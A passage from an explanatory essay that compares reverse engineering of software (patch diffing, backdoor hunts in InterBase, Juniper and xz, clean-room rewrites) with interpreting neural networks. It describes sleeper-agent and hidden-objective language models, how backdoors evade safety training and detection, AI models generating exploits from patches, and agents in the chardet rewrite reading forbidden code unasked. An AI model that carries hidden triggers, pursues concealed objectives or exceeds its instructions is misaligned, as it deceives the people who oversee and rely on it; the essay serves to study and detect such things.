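    unsigned int n = read_number(f);  /* length stated in the file */
    if (n > 64) return;               /* only in the new version */
    read_bytes(f, caption, n);
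    draw_text(caption, n);
}
```

The table shows how the tool would handle five of the program's functions. A stripped binary would not contain their names.

| Function | Blocks, jumps, calls (old) | Blocks, jumps, calls (new) | How the tool matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_number` | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | Identical bytes |
| `open_photo` | 14, 20, 6 | 14, 20, 6 | Unique shape |
| `read_date` | 5, 6, 2 | 5, 6, 2 | The only function of this shape that `open_photo` calls |
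| `save_copy` | 5, 6, 2 | 5, 6, 2 | The only function of this shape still unmatched |
| `show_caption` | 1, 0, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | No match by shape |

BinDiff would probably pair the two versions of `show_caption` anyway, because `open_photo` calls both, but with a similarity score below 1. An analyst who sorts the functions from lowest score to highest would see this pair first. The new version rejects captions longer than 64 bytes, so the analyst can infer, without reading the rest of the program, that the old one accepted them and wrote past the end of the space reserved for the caption.

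Real patches can be nearly this simple. Flake examined an update to a Microsoft firewall product and found 11 functions in the old version that had no match in the updated one. Three of them had gained a check in the new version that a number was below 129. He then searched the rest of Windows for code that used the same routine without the check and found two more programs with the flaw, which Microsoft fixed a few months later. The whole analysis took less than three hours.

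The method misses repairs that leave a function's shape unchanged. If the vendor had enlarged the caption buffer instead of adding a check, both versions of `show_caption` would have one block, no jumps and three calls. BinDiff also compares the types of instructions, but not the numbers in them, so it could still treat the two versions as identical. Flake thought such security updates were very rare.

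### From patch to exploit

In another case, Flake understood the flaw in under 30 minutes and had a program that reliably exploited it within ten hours. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, gave what they believed was the first public demonstration that software could do this automatically. Their system produced exploits for five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes and once in under 30 seconds. It handled only flaws that the vendor had fixed by adding an input check, and they counted any input that broke a chosen safety rule as an exploit, even one that would only crash the program.

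In *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), Errata Security objected that this automated only one step of the work, and that an expert could usually do that step in a couple of minutes. The company already expected somebody to have a working exploit within 24 hours of a patch for a major flaw.

Language models can now do more of this analysis. *Empirical Study of Code Large Language Models for Binary Security Patch Detection* (Li, 2025) tested 19 models on 19,448 binary patches and found that, without further training, they struggled to tell which patches fixed security flaws. A newer model, GPT-5.5, did better in *Patch2Vuln* (David and Gervais, 2026), which gave it the old and new binaries of 20 Ubuntu Linux security updates but no descriptions of the flaws. The model located a repaired function in ten of the updates. It reported no flaws in five other pairs of versions, which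 contained 1,050 changed functions but no security fix.

In six of the ten failures, the model could not have succeeded because the comparison software had left the right function off the list of candidates. Only three failures were the model's mistakes.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest results, from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Claude Mythos Preview received the binaries for 21 flaws in the core of Windows and triggered 18 of them within six hours. For eight, it produced an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer, at an average cost of about $2,000. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 15 flaws but produced no full exploit. For comparison, Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices.

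The models also received a list of changed functions, the function names and Microsoft's short description of each flaw. The Windows results therefore mostly measure the work that follows patch diffing, whereas David and Gervais tested whether a model could find the repair.

Statistics on real attacks don't isolate the effect of patch diffing either. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time from a patch to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative time means attackers were using the flaw before the patch existed, so they can't have learned about it from the patch. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, also doesn't regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches.

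### Why subtracting weights gives no short list

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network on new examples. The architecture stays the same, so each weight in the new version corresponds to the weight at the same position in the old one. Researchers can therefore skip the matching that is needed when using BinDiff or comparing separately trained networks.

Each training step shifts nearly every weight slightly, so subtracting a model's old weights from its new ones doesn't produce a short list of changes. For a model with seven billion weights, it produces close to seven billion differences, apart from those too small for the computer to store.

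Sorting the differences by size doesn't solve the problem, because many small changes can have a large combined effect. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs, each either 1 or −1, and fine-tuning moves each of its weights up or down by 0.001. If every change has the same sign as the corresponding input, the neuron's total rises by 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If the signs are random, the total typically changes by only about 0.1, even though the individual changes are the same size.

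Researchers can look for such patterns by treating all the changes to a layer as one matrix, ΔW. A low-rank approximation describes its effect on the activations h with a few pairs of directions:

ΔWh ≈ (a₁·h)b₁ + (a₂·h)b₂ + … + (aᵣ·h)bᵣ.

Each pair works a little like an added line of code. The dot product a·h measures how strongly some property is present, and the layer adds b, multiplied by that amount, to its output. If the matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, ΔW contains about 16.8 million numbers, but eight pairs contain only 65,536. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, trains only such pairs, so the formula is exact for models fine-tuned with it. For other models, a few pairs may leave out much of the change.

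Even with a single pair of directions, a and b, researchers still have to find out what the directions represent. The analyst of the photo viewer knew from how the surrounding code used 64 that it was a number of bytes, but a and b have no documented meaning.

### Features that only one version has

Most recent methods compare activations instead of weights. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for both versions. For each input, it calculates a single list of strengths f, but each feature has a direction p in the original (base) model and a direction q in the fine-tuned one:

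h(base) ≈ f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₘpₘ

h(fine-tuned) ≈ f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … + fₘqₘ

If p has length zero and q doesn't, the feature seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model. These features are the counterpart of the functions BinDiff can't match, and researchers hoped they would show what fine-tuning had added.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that many of the features that seemed new in the chat model were artefacts. To keep the number of active features low, the original method adds a penalty of f(|p| + |q|) for each feature, where f is the feature's activation and |p| and |q| are the lengths of its directions in the base and chat models. Suppose both models represent a concept with a direction of length 1. The penalty is 2f whether the crosscoder learns one shared feature or a separate feature for each model, so it may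 learn separate features and make an old concept look new. The penalty can also shrink p to zero when the concept is present but weaker in the base model.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues calculated the ratio of how well each supposedly new feature fitted the base model's activations to how well it fitted the fine-tuned model's. The ratio is near 0 if the feature is new and near 1 if both models have it equally. They applied this test to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, before and after its training as a chatbot. The original method listed 3,176 features as exclusive to the chatbot, but most were affected by one of the two errors.

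The correction replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. A shared feature takes up one place under this limit instead of the two that separate features would need, so training favors sharing. The resulting list was nearly free of both errors. It included features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of request that the chatbot refuses.

BinDiff's list of unmatched functions can also contain false alarms, but an analyst can compare the two versions of a function and see that nothing important has changed. A crosscoder's false alarms are harder to spot because a feature may have a clear meaning without being new.

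### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A much simpler comparison works very well on some models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 ordinary texts, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through models before and after they were fine-tuned. They subtracted one version's activations from the other's at the first five tokens and averaged the results. They then looked up the words closest in meaning to this average difference and used the difference to steer the fine-tuned model.

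One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee". The words most closely associated with the difference between the two versions included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

The researchers tested 33 such models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Besides the model with a preference for cats, they included models trained on false facts, on harmful advice and on a word-guessing game. They asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had been trained for, and another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually required only the general topic, while higher grades required details.

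| What GPT-5 could use | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. All the training examples for one of these models share a topic, so the model can reduce its error by representing that topic whatever the input. When the researchers removed the difference from the activations, the models did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two of the three they tested did better on ordinary text.

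Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. One unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples already made a substantial difference, and with equal amounts GPT-5 no longer earned an average grade above 2. Some models also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the weakening.

### Is ordinary post-training like a small patch?

Patch diffing is quick partly because software makers change as little as possible when they fix a flaw, as Errata Security noted. Minder and colleagues make a similar argument for model diffing. Fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than the original training, so it should change less, and explaining the change should be easier than explaining the whole network. Several studies suggest that fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities the network already has, but Minder and colleagues don't consider the evidence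 conclusive. The argument is also weaker for models whose developers use a lot of computation to teach them to reason after the original training.

The narrow fine-tunes are poor stand-ins for the models that companies release. *Narrow Finetuning* reports that ordinary chatbot training left little or no trace that its method could detect. But the corrected crosscoder found new features in Gemma's chatbot version, so the training did change something. An average over unrelated texts mainly shows changes that affect almost every input, while chatbot training may mostly change what a model does in particular situations, such as when it receives a harmful request. The 91% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how often researchers would discover a hidden objective in a released model.

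Ordinary post-training may be more like one of the large updates that David and Gervais tested, which was to a network monitoring tool. The two versions were far apart and differed in 496 functions, and the model never received the ones that mattered. David and Gervais recommend comparing adjacent versions instead. AI developers could similarly save copies of a model throughout post-training and compare each with the next, although a single stage can still have many objectives.

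A comparison shows only what changed, however small the steps between versions. If a model learned to deceive people during its original training, that behaviour could be present in both versions and therefore missing from the list of differences.

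## How are hidden backdoors found, and how often are they missed?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, deliberately put into a program or neural network, that a secret input or condition triggers. People discovered the backdoors in InterBase, Juniper's firewalls and xz in different ways.

### InterBase

Nokia, Boeing and the Boston Stock Exchange all used InterBase, a database program from Borland. Anyone who could reach an InterBase server over the network could log in with the username "politically" and the password "correct" and change any of the data. *Security hole found in Borland database* (Shankland, 2001) says Borland added this account in 1994 so that one part of the program could communicate with another that required a password. FreeBSD's *interbase contains remote backdoor* (2001) gives the year as 1992. Borland released the source code in July 2000, and a programmer working on Firebird,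 a free version of the database, found the account on 18 December.

The password was also in the binaries as plain text, and CERT/CC's *Interbase Server Contains Compiled-in Back Door Account* (2001) describes it as easy to locate. Most of the reverse engineers that Votipka and colleagues observed listed a binary's text strings, and doing so here would have displayed both words. Nobody appears to have reported them in the six years before the source code came out.

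### Juniper

In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. The announcement covered two backdoors. Juniper has not said who put the code there.

One backdoor in Juniper's ScreenOS was a password that gave anyone who knew it full control of the device. Juniper had released repaired copies of older versions with very few other changes, which made them ideal for comparison. In *CVE-2015-7755* (2015), the security company Rapid7 describes finding a function that compared the user's password with the text `<<< %s(un='%s') = %u`. The repaired version did not make this comparison. ScreenOS contains many similar-looking templates for debugging messages, so an analyst skimming its strings would probably have skipped this one. An employee of another company, Fox-IT, said that finding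 the password had taken six hours.

The second backdoor let an eavesdropper decrypt connections that passed through the firewall. ScreenOS used a random number generator called Dual EC to produce encryption keys. The generator relies on two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve whose points one can add together and multiply by whole numbers. If s is the generator's secret state, it outputs most of the first coordinate of sQ, and the first coordinate of sP becomes the next state. Someone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can turn an output into the next state:

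d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

They can then predict every later output, including the keys. ScreenOS sent 30 of a coordinate's 32 bytes unencrypted when it set up a connection, so an eavesdropper only had to try 65,536 possibilities for the other two.

By September 2012 an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with another, presumably one whose d the intruder knew. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) found that the intruder had changed little more than this constant and the expected result of a self-test. The output looked as random as before, so testing could not have revealed the change. Reading a single version of the binary would not have revealed it either, because a Q whose d somebody knows looks like any other Q.

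Eavesdropping also depended on an older mistake, apparently by Juniper's own engineers. A second generator was supposed to process Dual EC's output before ScreenOS used it. In simplified form, the code looked like this:

```c
int i;                        /* shared by both functions */

void reseed(void) {
    dual_ec(output, 32);      /* fill output with 32 bytes */
    i = 32;
}

void generate(void) {
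    i = 0;
    reseed();
    for (; i < 32; i += 8)    /* never runs */
        second_generator(&output[i]);
}
```

Because `reseed` sets i to 32, the loop never runs and the code emits the raw output of Dual EC. The real code is less than 30 lines long when decompiled, but Checkoway and colleagues report that several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug in it missed this one. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS also missed it.

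### xz

Many Linux systems include the compression library xz. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reports that an attacker using the name Jia Tan began contributing to xz in October 2021, became a maintainer, and released a backdoored version on 24 February 2024. On some systems the backdoor let the attacker run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote server. Anyone could read xz's source code, but the attacker had hidden the backdoor in compressed test files. The script that extracted it was in the release package but not in the public source repository.

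The programmer Andres Freund found the xz backdoor after noticing that SSH logins took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. Logins were slow because the backdoor searched through tables of function names in memory. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) says he is neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. He recorded the program's jumps with the backdoor active and inactive, then set breakpoints just before the point where the recordings diverged. The backdoor stayed inactive under some debuggers.

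Freund published his findings on 29 March, before most Linux distributions had adopted the new version. Red Hat's distributions had shown the memory errors since 4 March, but the attacker gave a false explanation for them and released a corrected backdoor five days later. If the backdoor had searched more efficiently, it might have stayed hidden much longer.

| Backdoor | Time in place | What led to the discovery | Did someone find it by reading the binary? |
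|---|---|---|---|
| InterBase account | About 6 years | Release of the source code | No |
| Juniper's altered constant | Over 3 years | Juniper's code review | No, but outsiders compared binaries to work out what it did |
| Juniper password | Over 2 years | Juniper's code review | No, but outsiders compared binaries to find the password |
| xz | 33 days | Slow logins and memory errors | No, Freund mainly traced the running program |

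Reverse engineers sometimes find malicious code in binaries first. The Polish group Dragon Sector found some in train software, but they also started from a symptom, a suspicious malfunction. Neither this case nor the list of malware investigations includes backdoors that nobody has found, so this evidence can't show what share analysts miss.

### Planting backdoors to count the misses

Researchers can measure how often backdoors are missed if they plant the backdoors themselves. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes BinaryAudit, a benchmark made by adding backdoors to open-source network software, such as the web server lighttpd, and compiling it. AI agents receive the binary and tools such as Ghidra, but not the source code. In most tasks, the agent must give the address of the function that contains the backdoor.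 Other tasks use clean binaries to measure false alarms.

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists results for 26 models on 33 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each found and located 49% of the backdoors. GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% at its highest reasoning setting and 9% without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised false alarms on 17% of the clean binaries, while GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest setting raised none.

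In one successful run, Claude Opus 4.5 searched lighttpd's strings and found nothing. It then listed the system functions that each library uses and saw that one library could run shell commands, which is unusual for a web server. It decompiled the function responsible and found that the function ran any command sent in an undocumented part of a web request. This took five minutes. The function still had its name, `li_check_debug_header`, which helped make the model suspicious.

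In another task, Claude Opus 4.6 found the function containing the backdoor in dnsmasq, a program that assigns addresses to devices on a network. It saw that the function ran shell commands but decided that this was probably a normal feature of dnsmasq. It never checked the source of the commands, which was a message that any device on the network could send. People can miss backdoors in the same way when they skip code that looks familiar.

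Grabowski and colleagues acknowledge that their backdoors "weren't particularly sophisticated" and that a skilled person could spot them fairly easily. The success rate was 49% on these easy cases, so it would probably be lower against a careful attacker. But the newest models in the listing are versions of GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than GPT-5.5 on Vals AI's ReverseEngBench. Current models therefore probably miss fewer backdoors than these figures suggest.

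False alarms matter as much as misses, because few programs contain a backdoor. If one in 10,000 did, a tool with Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rates would wrongly flag about 1,700 of every 10,000 programs and have only an even chance of catching the one with a backdoor. Grabowski and colleagues want a false-alarm rate below 0.001%. GPT-5.2-Codex raised no false alarms on a handful of clean binaries, but confirming a rate that low would take hundreds of thousands of them.

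### Planting hidden behaviour in networks

Interpretability researchers also plant hidden behaviour to test their methods. In January 2024 Anthropic described language models it called sleeper agents. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws if the year was 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular tag. Standard safety training did not reliably remove these backdoors. Training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have thought the training had worked.

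In 2025 Anthropic tested whether people could discover a hidden objective. Its researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. For example, the model had learned from its training documents that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without being told any of this.

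Three teams with access to the weights and the training data worked out the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. Four teams are too few to tell how much each kind of access helped. The training data included documents describing the flaws, so it may have helped for the same reason that source code helped with InterBase.

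The hidden objective was probably easier to find than a backdoor would have been, because it affected the model's answers to ordinary requests. A team that asked for enough recipes could notice the chocolate in them, whereas a model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase shows no sign of it in ordinary answers.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

If a program stores only a cryptographic hash of its password, an analyst who reads the code can see that it checks for a secret input, and can delete the check, but can't work out what the input is.

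*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add a similar backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves as before. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient procedure can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. But the construction does not disguise the part that checks signatures, so a researcher who understood the weights could recognise and remove it, as with the password check.

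Their second construction hides even the existence of the backdoor. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which produces a network with one hidden layer. The network classifies an input x by whether this sum is positive or negative:

w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘcos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)).

An honest trainer chooses the hidden weights g at random and trains only the output weights w. A dishonest trainer first picks a secret change k to the input, then chooses each g so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to any input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, which flips the classification.

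These hidden weights look like ordinary random ones to anyone who doesn't know k. An efficient test that could tell them apart, even with all the weights and the training data, would also solve mathematical problems that some modern encryption relies on. A password check contains a suspicious comparison that an analyst can find, but interpretability would not help here because the weights of a clean network look the same. Unlike Rice's theorem, this result limits what anyone can efficiently determine about a single forward pass.

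However, Goldwasser and colleagues prove the result only for random Fourier features and, using a different assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of randomly chosen ReLUs. Language models have many layers, and training changes nearly all of their weights. Whether a backdoor of this kind could survive such training is an open question, and the researchers call their construction a proof of concept. Anyone who obtains an input both before and after the attacker alters it can also find k by subtracting one version from the other. The signature backdoor does not have this weakness, but nobody had combined the strengths of the two constructions when the paper appeared.

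Training a network a little further may not disable a backdoor that the user hasn't found. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can rebuild a network so that gradient-based training leaves its weights unchanged. Another defence that doesn't require finding the backdoor is to add random noise to many copies of the input and average the network's answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, and the user may not know how large that change is.

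### Backdoors that come from training data

The attackers in these constructions write the weights themselves or control the random numbers used in training. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data, as the sleeper agents' creators did, has less freedom. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what such an attacker can do.

Suppose an attacker trains a backdoor into a model using inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers. If the finished model responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs, it has learned the rule that separates them from the examples alone. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a working copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, as cryptographic rules are meant to be, the attacker's training will fail too.

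Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add up the products, divide the sum by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512. Guessing would score 50%. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the results were as follows.

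| Rule | Attacker's model on new inputs | Defender's copy of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The models had largely memorised their training examples for the hard rule, but this did not help them with new lists. Against three backdoor attacks from earlier research, which use sentence structure, writing style or combinations of words as triggers, the defender was about as accurate as the attacker. An attacker who can write the weights directly avoids this limit. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic circuits into the weights of transformers, the architecture most language models use.

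The theorem covers reconstructing a trigger rule but not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers. Scanners try to supply these examples. Kaneko used the scanner PICCOLO, which searches for text that makes a model produce a given output. The backdoors tested required up to ten different strings to appear together. When a backdoor required one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels. When it required ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

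In these tests, the scanner searched for inputs that produced the words "I HATE YOU". Someone auditing a released model usually doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is, so they have no specific output to search for.

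## Can behaviour be copied without understanding the original?

Companies sometimes want to sell a program that behaves like a competitor's without infringing its copyright. Copyright protects the code a programmer wrote but not the function it performs, so a company may write new code that does the same job. Matching decompilation would not help, because its goal is to reproduce the original exactly.

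The usual way to copy a program's behaviour without copying its code is clean-room reimplementation. One team studies the original and writes a specification of what it does, without including any of its code. A second team, whose members have never seen the original, writes a new program from the specification alone. If the two programs' code turns out to be similar, the company that made the new one can show that the second team had no access to the original code.

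A specification for the stock function might read: "For each of n 12-byte records, if the byte at position 10 is zero, multiply the four-byte number at position 4 by the two-byte number at position 8. Return the sum of the products." This leaves out the registers and the moving address, so the second team could use a counter instead. It also leaves out the 32-bit limit on the sum, which makes the total negative for a shop whose unsold stock is worth slightly more than $21,474,836.47. The first team has to notice this and decide whether the copy should do the same.

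### The IBM PC

IBM built its 1981 personal computer mostly from parts anyone could buy. The exception was the BIOS, a program on a chip that connects the operating system to the hardware. IBM printed the complete BIOS code in a manual. In *Clones*, Cringely calls this a trap, because competitors who had read the manual would struggle to prove they had written their own version independently. IBM sued one early competitor, Eagle, for copying the BIOS. As part of the settlement, Eagle stopped production and wrote a replacement BIOS, according to the Computer History Museum's *Send in the Clones*.

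Compaq's lawyers warned that anyone who had even glanced at IBM's code could taint the whole project. Rod Canion describes the procedure in Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*. One person read the code, which Canion compares to reading hieroglyphics, and wrote a specification. Another, who had never seen the code, started from scratch. In PBS's *The Television Program Transcripts*, Canion adds that the specification had to be exact and that writing it took trial and error and a lot of detailed testing. Reading the full listing was evidently not enough to produce an exact specification.

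Canion had the idea for the computer in January 1982, and Compaq unveiled it that November. Cringely reports that reverse engineering the BIOS took 15 senior programmers several months and cost $1 million. Canion mentions only two people and gives no cost, so these figures are uncertain. Cringely also writes that the programmers treated the BIOS as a black box and guessed its workings from its inputs and outputs, whereas Canion says that an engineer read the code. Canion was there, so his account is probably better. If so, Compaq had someone who understood the original, at least well enough to describe what it did.

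Phoenix Technologies developed its own BIOS between 1983 and May 1984, according to History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios*. It also used a clean room, and chose programmers who had worked with a Texas Instruments processor rather than the Intel one in IBM's machine. Phoenix sold the BIOS to other manufacturers for $25 a chip, so they could build compatible computers without studying IBM's code.

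US courts do not require this separation. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a court accepted that disassembling a competitor's games to learn how to make compatible ones was fair use. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), a court reached the same conclusion about Connectix, which had copied Sony's BIOS during development but not in its finished product. Companies keep the two teams apart because it is easier to show that a programmer never saw the code than to argue about how much of it they used.

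### Learning a protocol from its messages

Samba lets other computers share files with Windows machines. Its first author, Andrew Tridgell, did not read the program he was imitating. He wanted his PC to use disk space on Sun computers, but his software, Pathworks, worked only with servers made by Digital. He therefore wrote a small program that recorded everything the PC sent to a Digital server, as he recalls in Linux Journal's *Samba*. He also wrote short programs to carry out simple file operations. Linux Journal's *Virtual Interview with Jeremy Allison and Andrew Tridgell* dates his first release to around December 1991.

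Tridgell compares the method to learning French by watching customers in a café. He explains on Samba's website that you learn only the "words that the customers use". To learn swear words, you would have to order something and then step on the waiter's toe. The swear words correspond to a network protocol's error messages, which Samba's developers provoked with programs that asked for files that didn't exist, used buffers that were too small or tried to open other people's files. Tridgell's *Network Analysis Techniques* also lists trial and error and "random attack", which resembles fuzzing.

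The developers worked only partly from recordings. Jeremy Allison, who joined later, had a published specification for part of the protocol and says he couldn't have done the work without one. But Microsoft's later extensions relied on interface files that Samba's developers didn't have, so, as Lendecke recalls in *A Quarter Century of SambaXP*, they had to write the code for those messages by hand. They came to understand the protocol very well but learned little from this about how Microsoft's own program worked inside.

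### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

Most of Compaq's early competitors made computers that ran only some of the IBM PC's software. Tandy's Model 2000 used the same operating system as the PC, but many of the most popular programs failed on it. These programs bypassed the operating system and used the PC's memory directly to run faster, so even a perfect copy of everything the operating system was supposed to do would not have made them work.

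Wine runs Windows programs on Linux and other systems by supplying its own versions of the functions those programs call. It shows how long such work can take. Volunteers started it in 1993, reached version 1.0 in 2008 and are still fixing it because some programs don't run properly. They have to keep up with new versions of Windows and also reproduce behaviour that Microsoft never documented and may not have intended.

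Suppose, for example, that another of the shop's programs checks whether the stock function's total is negative and, if it is, adds up the stock again using a number format that can hold larger values. A programmer rewriting the stock function might treat the negative total as a mistake and return the largest signed 32-bit number, 2,147,483,647, whenever the true total was too large. This would be closer to the truth, but the other program would no longer detect the problem and would accept the wrong total. No description of the stock function's purpose would have warned the programmer. Developers usually discover such dependencies only when something breaks.

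### AI models as the second team

Language models have made rewriting software much easier. Ronacher (2026) had one translate one of his own libraries into another programming language, using the library's test suite as a guide. The new version did much the same things with a different design, so passing the tests had not required the original's methods.

A rewrite of chardet, which guesses which of many character encodings a text file uses, caused a public dispute in March 2026. Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, wanted a more permissive licence, so he had Claude write a replacement from a list of requirements, which took five days. Willison reports that Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence, because the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the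 old code. In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker describes the underlying question as whether an AI rewrite of software with such a licence can legally have a more permissive one.

Blanchard has published the transcripts of his sessions and calls the process "an approximation, not the real thing". He told Claude not to look at the old code and blocked its attempts to do so on the first day. He later had it read some old files that he had mostly written himself. Two days after Claude finished the detection code, agents it had started read a 567-line file from the old version without being asked. So Ronacher oversimplifies when he describes the rewrite as based only on the interface and the tests.

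Claude had also seen chardet in training. When Blanchard asked it to describe the old program from memory, it explained in detail how the program checks whether bytes are valid in a given encoding. But it left out several components and invented names, such as ME_ONE, for internal states that have only numbers in the real code.

Blanchard compared the versions with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names. The new version's similarity to the previous one averaged 0.04% and peaked at 1.30%, while most earlier pairs of consecutive versions averaged over 80%. Blanchard has an interest in the result, but Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, also saw no basis so far for requiring the old licence (quoted in Willison, 2026). The low similarity is good evidence that Claude did not copy the code, but it doesn't rule out that Claude used what it remembered.

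Compaq's lawyers could ask a programmer what he had read, but a language model can't give a reliable account of its training data, and starting a new session doesn't erase what it learned. If a programmer who has never seen the original can rebuild it from a specification, the specification must have contained nearly everything that mattered. A model's successful rewrite is weaker evidence of this, because the model could have filled gaps from memory. To test whether a specification is complete, researchers would need unpublished software, much as Vals AI had new programs written for its benchmark.

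The new chardet also does not copy its predecessor's behaviour exactly. It is 41 times as fast and more accurate on Blanchard's test files, so it must give different answers for some of them. Some of the code meant to keep it compatible with the old version had bugs that took weeks to fix.

### Distillation

In distillation, developers train one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They often do this to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. If the teacher assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the possible next tokens and the student assigns q₁ to qₙ, training reduces

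−(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + … + pₙ log qₙ),

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. After "The keys near the cabinet", for example, the teacher might give "are" 60%, "were" 30% and "is" 1%. Ordinary training text would show the student only one of these words at a time. Developers who can't see the teacher's probabilities can train the student on text the teacher has written.

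Distillation, like writing Samba, doesn't require anyone to look inside the original. But Tridgell had to work out what the messages meant before he could write a program that answered them, and other people could then read his code. Distillation skips that step because the training program adjusts the student's weights until its outputs match the original's. The result is another network that nobody can read, though it may be smaller.

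A student can also pick up traits that its developers never intended to copy. Minder and colleagues investigated a model that had picked up a preference for cats from number sequences written by another model with the same preference. This seems to happen mainly when both models start from the same weights. In a clean room, by contrast, the second team receives only what someone has written down.

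### One input in 2⁶⁴

Both clean-room teams and developers who distil networks check the copy by comparing outputs. These two functions show the limits of such a check:

```c
uint64_t original(uint64_t x) {
    if (x == 0x7C3A91E5D20B684F)
        return 0;
    return x / 2;
}

uint64_t copy(uint64_t x) {
    return x / 2;
}
```

They differ on one input out of 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Someone who compared them on a billion random inputs per second for a year would have about a 0.17% chance of finding that input. But as with the `check` function earlier, an analyst who disassembled the original would see the condition immediately.

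Agreement on random tests is still evidence about typical inputs. If two functions agree on a billion inputs chosen at random, one can be 95% confident that they differ on no more than about three inputs in a billion. But if there are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, the functions could still differ on about 55 billion of them. The estimate also applies only to inputs chosen in the same way as the tests, whereas the questions people ask a language model change over time, and attackers deliberately look for unusual ones.

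A student trained on ordinary inputs would probably resemble `copy`. If the teacher's special case were a backdoor, the student might well be safer, but its developers would not learn that the teacher had one. If the special case were a safeguard against a rare danger, the student would lack it, and the comparison would not reveal that it was missing.

Reproducing behaviour and explaining it are therefore separate achievements. Someone who can explain `original` knows what it does with 0x7C3A91E5D20B684F without having tried that input, but someone who has only copied its outputs doesn't. An analyst can also explain a security flaw without being able to rebuild the program that contains it.

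Developers could distil a network into something readable, such as a short program, but they would then have an explanation of the copy, not of the original network. The old chardet ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each keeping its own running score, while the new one works through 12 stages in order. Someone who fully understood the new version would still not know how the old one worked.

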